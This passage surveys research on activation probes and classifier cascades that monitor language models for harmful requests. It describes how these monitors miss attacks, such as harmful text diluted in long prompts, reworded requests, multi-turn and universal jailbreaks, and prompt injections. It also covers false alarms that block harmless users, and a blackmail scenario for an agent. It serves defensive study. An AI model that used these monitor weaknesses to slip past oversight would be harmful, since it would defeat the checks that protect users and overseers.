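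The researchers made two changes to ordinary probe training. The first was to average the score over the last 16 tokens. Suppose ordinary tokens score −4 and an alarm goes off when the average passes zero. One stray token with a score of 10 would raise the average only to (10 − 60) / 16, or about −3.1. If the score rises to 2 and stays there, the average passes zero at the eleventh token. Averaging therefore reduces false alarms but delays real ones by a few words. Much shorter and much longer windows both made the probe worse. In deployment, Anthropic instead uses a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

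### Why the probe detects harm and does not predict it

The second change addresses a mismatch between the training labels, which mark a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, and the probe's task, which is to score every token. Suppose two conversations both open with a question about how banks verify callers. One goes on to a request for a scam script, and the other ends with thanks. With an ordinary loss, training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, because half of the exchanges that start this way are labelled harmful. The probe would then be forecasting whether harm will follow, based on how often it did in the training data, where harm is far more common than in real traffic.

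Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens that already have a high score. If m is the smoothed score at a token, the weight of that token is

u = e^m / (sum of e^m over all tokens in the exchange)

and the loss for the exchange is the sum of u × ℓ, where ℓ is the ordinary penalty at each token. For a harmful exchange, ℓ is −log p, which is large when the probe gives a low probability of harm. For a harmless one, it is −log(1 − p), which is large when the probability is high.

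An invented exchange with only three readings shows the effect.

| Part of the exchange | Smoothed score | Weight | Penalty with a harmful label | Penalty with a harmless label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −4 | 0.002 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | −4 | 0.002 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| End | 2 | 0.995 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Loss with equal weights | | | 2.72 | 0.72 |
| Loss with the new weights | | | 0.15 | 2.12 |

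If the exchange is harmful, equal weights give a loss of 2.72, nearly all of it from the first two readings, so training would raise the probe's score on a harmless opening. With the new weights, the loss is 0.15, so the probe can score the opening low and the ending high with almost no penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the one high reading adds about three times as much loss as it would with equal weights. This larger penalty suits a monitor that checks text as it appears, because a single false alarm stops the rest of the answer.

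The loss therefore trains the probe to respond when harm is present, and does little to train it to detect harm in advance. In the four-message conversation about the aunt, a well-trained probe should fire when the user requests a script, but not earlier, when the user asks how banks verify callers. It can flag the conversation before the harmful answer ends, but not before the harm starts.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

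The production system is a cascade. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes, and if the score passes a threshold, a text classifier finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose a toxicology student's question scores 3 on the probe and −5 on the classifier. The final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−5) = −0.6, which is below a threshold of zero, so the model would continue answering. Because the probe's alarm only triggers a second check, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

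Combining the probe with the text classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. The two seem to make different errors, since they agreed less about which attacks looked most harmful than two text classifiers did. This suggests that activations give a monitor some information that a text classifier misses, rather than only letting it reach the same judgement with less compute. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

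In December 2025, Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which tests a system alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of all exchanges to the second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The second check therefore cleared about 109 exchanges for every one it flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues also give an example of how much computation a probe needs. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a probe needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A small separate model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

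The traffic and cost figures can be put together if one assumes, for illustration, that an average exchange has 1,000 tokens.

| Checks on a million exchanges | Operations |
|---|---|
| Small model on everything | 8,000,000 trillion |
| Probe on everything | 377 trillion |
| Small model on the 55,000 escalated exchanges | 440,000 trillion |

The cascade needs about one eighteenth of the computation required to run the small model on everything, and the probe accounts for less than a thousandth of that. The cascade's computation therefore depends almost entirely on how many exchanges the probe escalates. In an earlier cascade, which used a text classifier for both stages, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the computation because it had to read everything. Replacing that classifier with a probe cut the total by a factor of about eight.

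### What the red-teaming showed

Anthropic tested each version of the system by paying outside participants up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on a whole set of harmful questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

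| System | Added computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

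The saving in computation is the clearest result, though much of the drop between the second and third rows came from newer models and faster software rather than from the probe.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the early and late tests. The results support the claim that the system using less compute is about as hard to break as those using more, but they don't support a precise ranking.

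Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the normal detail. They had also found no comparably detailed jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke that system with a universal jailbreak, using automated tools and considerable effort. Finding no such jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that a system is secure.

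Refusal rates also improved less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for its original classifiers. But their own implementation of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had slightly lower rates than the final one.

### Building a guard from many layers

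Separate guard models can also benefit from reading internal signals. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, point out that a guard model normally gives its verdict as generated text, so it uses only the output of its last layer. Their SIREN method instead trains a linear probe at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest remaining weights. It then feeds the selected neurons' activations into a small network that classifies the text, giving more influence to layers whose probes performed well.

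Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models that other developers had finetuned from the same underlying models. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over seven benchmarks. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text.

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
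| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN was trained on examples from the same seven benchmarks, which probably explains part of its lead. But it also did better on a set of written reasoning it was not trained on, by an average of 11.2 points among the largest models. The best single layers were in the middle of the network, and combining layers improved on them by about eight points. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe on all layers did best, so information about harm seems to be spread through the network.

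Unlike Anthropic's probe, SIREN in these tests read the activations of its own underlying model as that model processed text from people and other models. The results therefore show that a guard model's middle layers contain useful information about harm, but not that the model writing an answer had recognised the harm. Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard model that generates its verdict needs about four times as much computation as SIREN. The difference would be larger if SIREN read the activations of the model already answering the user.

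### Rules made from separate signals

A probe that outputs a single harm score doesn't show why it raised an alarm, and it must be retrained whenever the policy changes. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect 23 separate elements in a model's activations, such as making a threat, creating content or discussing tax. A developer can combine these elements into rules without retraining anything.

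| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation |
| Phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information) | Create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information) |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics |

To get examples of an element, the researchers told the model to think about that element while revising a few hundred short texts, and recorded its activations as it wrote. Simply feeding the texts to the model gave a weaker signal.

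In the conversation about the aunt, a question about how phone fraud works might activate "personal information" without activating "create content", so the phishing rule would not fire. The request for a script would probably activate both. The developer could then see which elements fired and at which words.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful conversations flagged and the share of harmless ones not flagged. GAVEL scored 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the text classifier Llama Guard 4 and 0.92 for a classifier that learned each kind of misuse as a whole from the model's activations. The comparison with the activation classifier is more useful for judging GAVEL's rules, because both monitors read activations. The rules cut false alarms from 7% to under 1%. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds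 to the 31.8 the model took to produce each token.

Given only the text and a description of what to look for, GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL on undisguised conversations. When the researchers diluted the harmful material with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those that produced election propaganda. GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category.

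GAVEL's low false-alarm rate did not fully carry over to ordinary conversations. GPT-4.1 had written both the training examples and the nine sets of test conversations. GAVEL wrongly flagged 0.8% of conversations in one existing collection of harmless dialogue and 8.8% in another. By comparison, Anthropic's cascade refused 0.05% of exchanges. Broad rules may partly explain the false alarms. For example, the election rule, as written, could flag a student's essay on voting systems. The tests also let a rule combine elements from anywhere in a conversation, so a long conversation has more chances to satisfy a rule by accident.

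### Does the alarm come before the refusal?

No published study appears to directly compare when a probe fires with when the model refuses. Cunningham and colleagues removed refusals from their set of jailbreaks and counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the answer, even if the model had already written something harmful. Rozenfeld and colleagues recorded whether GAVEL flagged a conversation, but not how early. In AERIC's timing test, the models were instructed not to refuse.

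Jiao and colleagues measured detection timing relative to harmful text, using passages that people had marked as where a model's written reasoning became unsafe. SIREN caught more of these cases than the text monitor Qwen3Guard-Stream, both at the end of the marked passage and up to 256 tokens later. The earliest reading was therefore taken only once the passage was complete. SIREN also averages activations over all the text so far, so a long harmless opening could delay its response to a short harmful passage.

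The studies of single requests come closer to answering this question. Hauke and colleagues compared the two signals, but on only 20 unsafe requests and with a tool too slow for live monitoring. Latent Guard reads the model's internal features at the end of the request, so its signal always comes before a visible refusal.

A direct test could find that a monitor flags some harmful requests no sooner than the model refuses them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku received the disguised bomb request, it changed course only nine words after its harm features had become strong. With the invented scores used above, a probe averaging over 16 tokens would need eleven tokens to respond, so it might have fired at about the same time as the model refused, after the same sentence of instructions. Averaging over fewer tokens would have triggered the alarm earlier but caused more false alarms.

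### What a flag can trigger

A monitor prevents harm only if its alarms trigger a response. GAVEL is designed to let developers stop the model, replace the answer with prepared text, or steer the activations away from the harmful behaviour, but Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the detection. Steering would need its own tests, because the edits that restored refusals in Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay experiments also made some models refuse far more harmless requests.

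Google DeepMind has deployed probes on Gemini, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own systems in documents from the second half of 2026. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a cascade to guard against misuse for hacking. A probe reads the activations on all traffic, and a language model classifier checks what the probe flags. The two scores together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents when training the classifiers, because it considers them the most likely route to widespread abuse.

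The rules for blocking requests reflect policy as well as harm. Claude Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps programmers fix their own software, but not in compiled programs, where Anthropic considers the search more often intended for an attack. Defensive security professionals can apply to have some blocks lifted.

In September, Anthropic described the same arrangement for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.1. The probe escalates traffic related to cybersecurity, so it is closer to a topic filter than a harm detector. The second classifier has to separate harmful requests from the rest. Most interfaces then send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers flagged requests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

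A fallback makes false alarms less harmful because an innocent user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Claude Fable 5, reports that Anthropic's own apps switched flagged prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while developers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had enabled a fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

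According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), activation classifiers monitor the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. Pignati (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Security*, a security company's blog post about the card, describes an intermediate step in which the text stops appearing while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it resume. This pause is useful when a signal is early but uncertain, because a false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it.

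OpenAI says Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. It acknowledges that the safeguards also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI kept building on these safeguards for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face stricter limits. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably, which leaves fewer harmful requests for the monitors to catch. In OpenAI's tests with hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

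## Why do such monitors miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones?

Harmful requests are rare, so even a monitor with a very low error rate can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Over a million requests, the results would be:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
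| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 1,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 flags, about 9%, would be right. Detecting all 100 harmful requests would hardly change that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99.9% of the original monitor's flags would be right, so such a test can make a monitor look far more reliable than it would be in use.

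A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also detects 95% of harmful requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones it receives. About 90 harmful and 10 harmless requests would remain flagged, so 90% of the final flags would be right. But if both checks respond to the same frightening words, the second will clear far fewer false alarms.

### Probes that learn the wording

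Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes often learn how harmful requests are usually worded rather than what makes them harmful. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the final layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training.

They then tested the same kind of probe on datasets it had not seen. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from one of two public sets. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven models.

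| Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Larger models did no better. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy near zero means the probe put almost every unfamiliar harmful request on the harmless side of its threshold. The probe may still have scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, but accuracy at a single threshold can't show this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. A developer can reset the threshold but needs examples of the new traffic to do so.

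Wang and colleagues next compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple method that counts how often words and short phrases appear in harmful and harmless training examples. Naive Bayes doesn't use a model's activations, yet it matched the probes on familiar data, scoring between 84% and 100% and mostly above 95%. A probe could therefore have scored well on these datasets by detecting only words, although the match doesn't prove that these probes did so.

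A third test kept the form of harmful requests and removed the harm. GPT-4o rewrote each request with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should call the rewrites harmless. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless rewrites to change their style as well. These are the results for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench:

| Model | Accuracy on original requests | Harmless rewrites called harmless | Reworded rewrites called harmless |
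|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The 24.4% in the first row means the probe flagged about three quarters of the harmless rewrites. Across all combinations of models and datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain frightening words.

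The second column of results is strong evidence that the probes had not learned to detect harm. The recovery in the last column is harder to interpret. These probes tend to classify anything unfamiliar as harmless, even a dangerous request, so rewording a request in almost any new style might have had the same effect. Some of the rewrites may also have been odd, because GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements and given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

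### Is the training data at fault?

Wang and colleagues found similar failures with activations from the first, middle and last layers, and with three types of classifier. They conclude that the problem is inherent to probing. But they did not add harmless requests worded like harmful ones to the training data. With their data, a probe could make almost no errors by learning the style of AdvBench, so training did not require it to learn anything else.

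One of Wang and colleagues' own results supports this objection. When they asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. They accept that the models can recognise harm and that the limitation lies in the probes. But they did not ask the models about the harmless rewrites, so this result explains the missed attacks better than the false alarms.

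A model may also compute a clearer judgement when asked for one. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to classify the user's message, used a probe to read the activations at the end of the instruction, and removed the instruction before the model answered. On datasets left out of the probe's training, the instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about four percentage points and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. In Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

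*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) is the most direct test of the training data, although it studies a different kind of attack, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. In the usual tests, simple statistics about text length and position in the conversation detected these prompt injections with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without access to the model.

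Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice formatted like an injection. They trained the same classifier with and without these examples on six open models. The table gives the median share that each version flagged at the standard threshold.

| Test material | Ordinary training data | Harmless matches added |
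|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications: same moment, no injection | 59% | 17% |
| Familiar applications: harmless look-alike | 95% | 11% |
| Familiar applications: real attack in plain text | 97% | 96% |
| New applications: same moment, no injection | 39% | 6% |
| New applications: harmless look-alike | 81% | 10% |
| New applications: real attack in plain text | 89% | 58% |

Better training data removed most of the false alarms without any change to the model or the type of probe, so the original data had caused them. In new applications, the better data also made the probe miss more plain-text attacks, but much of that loss depends on the threshold. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal material from the training applications, the new probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 69% for the old one.

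Other evidence suggests that probes can detect more than wording. Kwon's test varied harm and frightening words separately, and the probe's score depended mostly on harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that when harmless examples closely resemble harmful ones, the harm signal peaks in later layers than it does with easy examples. This would be expected if the model has to work out harm from context. The harder examples also exposed weaker harm signals in lower-resource languages.

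But better data does not fully solve the problem. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes on 168,440 examples from 29 datasets. The AUROC was 0.998 on familiar data, but fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, when they tested on a dataset left out of training. Ordinary typing errors also lowered detection. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes clearly outperformed word-based detection on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

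Collecting more examples may not help either. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) finds that how much data a probe needs depends on how many kinds of cases the data must cover. For probes that detect harmful replies, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more varied training data helped guard models detect some new kinds of failure but not others. Narrow training data therefore explains much of what Wang and colleagues observed, especially the false alarms, but no one has yet found a mixture of data that makes a probe reliable on every new kind of request.

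### A harmful sentence in a long prompt

Google DeepMind faced a version of this problem when it built monitors for requests to help with hacking. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly using prompts of under 10,000 tokens. But users can give Gemini up to about a million tokens, for example by pasting in whole codebases. The researchers tested such cases by placing harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code.

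A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks because the surrounding text diluted the harmful passage's score. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 50) / 100 = 1.5, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same passage gives an average of (200 − 99,950) / 100,000, or about −1, which is below the threshold.

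MultiMax, one of the researchers' new designs, takes maximums instead:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small network has transformed it, and vₕ is the list of learned weights for head h, one of several separate detectors. Each head keeps only its highest score from anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds these scores. In the example, a single head would score both prompts 4, because extra harmless text can't lower a maximum.

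Extra text can raise the maximum score, though. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger an alarm. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would then have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens a 59% chance. The researchers therefore also tried a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The table compares these designs on long prompts.

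| Classifier | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for each token) | 87.9% | 0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

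The attention probe handled long prompts well once its training included them, so its earlier failure came from its training data, as in the prompt-injection study. But adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token design did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

### A single technical term

Maximums and similar methods can also cause false alarms in short texts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) traces this to weak labels, which apply to whole exchanges, as they did for Anthropic's probe. The probe therefore has to learn during training which tokens are harmful. If a dangerous pathogen's name appears in most of the harmful exchanges, the probe can easily reduce its errors by giving that name a high score, which is called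 shortcut learning.

As a result, a probe may flag a novelist who asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease. Anthropic's earlier probe, which gave most weight to the highest-scoring stretch of text, made this mistake. Its training data already included many harmless scientific exchanges, so He and colleagues argue that the way a probe combines its scores also contributes to the error.

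Their remedy starts with the same 16-token averages that Anthropic used, then takes the mean of the eight highest, so that a brief peak counts for less. They also penalise uneven scores during training, but only on harmless exchanges. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made detection worse, because real evidence of harm may be concentrated in a few places.

The requirement for eight high averages is less strict than it sounds because the 16-token stretches overlap. Eight of them can come from the same 23 tokens, and one extreme token can raise them all. The method still worked better than Anthropic's earlier one. On conversations about biology with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982. But with false alarms held at 1%, the researchers report that the share of harmful exchanges detected rose by 35.55% relative to strong existing probes. Because harmful requests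 are rare, this second measure is a better guide to how useful a monitor would be.

He and colleagues also wrote 448 harmless prompts that contained alarming biological terms, in settings such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. All the probes, including the new one, did worse on these than on the ordinary tests. The performance of a text classifier finetuned for the task dropped about as much, so a second stage that reads only text may repeat some of a probe's false alarms. Most probes also flagged questions about how to win *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Long professional conversations full of technical terms remained difficult too, because their scores can stay high over many tokens, as they do in a harmful exchange.

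### Requests that attackers and defenders share

Monitors can raise false alarms even when they don't rely on a crude shortcut, because people who protect computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect harmless requests of this kind, such as asking how the 2017 attack on the credit agency Equifax exploited a known software flaw, or whether a piece of code contains vulnerabilities. They also generated conversations that seem to lead towards an attack but never become malicious.

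| Classifier | Ordinary short requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 20.9% |

Even complete language models, which can reason about a request's purpose, flagged many harmless security questions. A question's wording may not reveal its purpose, since a student and a burglar could ask the same thing. The probe missed more of the multi-turn attacks than either model did, but its training set contained only 41 such attacks.

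These error rates also depend on which mistakes the researchers considered most serious. To set the threshold, they gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on security questions, so one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. In an earlier version of the work, missed attacks had a weight of only 1, and the probes missed an extremely high share of attacks.

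Even with this emphasis, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would be too high for a monitor that blocks requests on its own. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the probe would flag about 70 harmless requests for each harmful one it received. The researchers therefore combined the probe with a language model in a two-threshold cascade. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only requests in between go to the language model. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

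When the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more requests to Flash eventually raised the error, because the probe was right about some requests that Flash misjudged. The cascade's advantage is uncertain, since most of the confidence intervals overlap, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that probes and text classifiers make partly different errors.

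No single design did best on every kind of test. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found one similar to MultiMax on its own. That probe closed about half of the gap between an ordinary attention probe and a perfect one, but it was not clearly better than the design the researchers had selected. The study also covered only requests, so it did not test how well these probes would detect harm partway through an answer. Determined adversaries can also adapt their attacks to such monitors, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of these attacks.

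### Recognising a situation without foreseeing the action

Showing that a probe can detect harm before it happens requires a harder test than accuracy on harmful and harmless requests. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested three ways of predicting harmful text or actions by AI agents. Each method found a real signal in the activations, but none gave reliable advance warning.

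The first used a direction that perfectly separated a finetuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the base model (AUROC 1.000) but did not predict when the model was about to do something unsafe. The direction crossed its threshold in none of 143 contexts taken from just before the assistant's turn, and in none of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe answer that the researchers had started for it.

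In the second test, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the unsafe opening of an answer and trained probes on the activations at the opening's last token. Probes identified the subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common outcome. When they trained probes on one subject and tested them on another, five of the six pairings showed no benefit. A probe could therefore seem to predict behaviour by detecting the subject, because some subjects lead to unsafe continuations more often than others.

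The third test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where an agent could commit blackmail. The emotion scores made sense as descriptions of the scenario. But when two versions began with the same text, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the first difference, just as the two requests about a partner's messages produce identical activations up to the word "messages". Steering with the emotion directions also looked less specific once the researchers compared it with steering towards unrelated subjects such as cats, weather and sports.

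These results come from three methods on three models, and they concern what an agent will do, not whether a user's request is harmful. Still, they weaken any claim that a high score early in a conversation shows that the model is planning or expecting harm. To support such a claim, researchers would need to compare runs of the same situation that differ only in outcome, then repeat the test in situations the probe has not seen.
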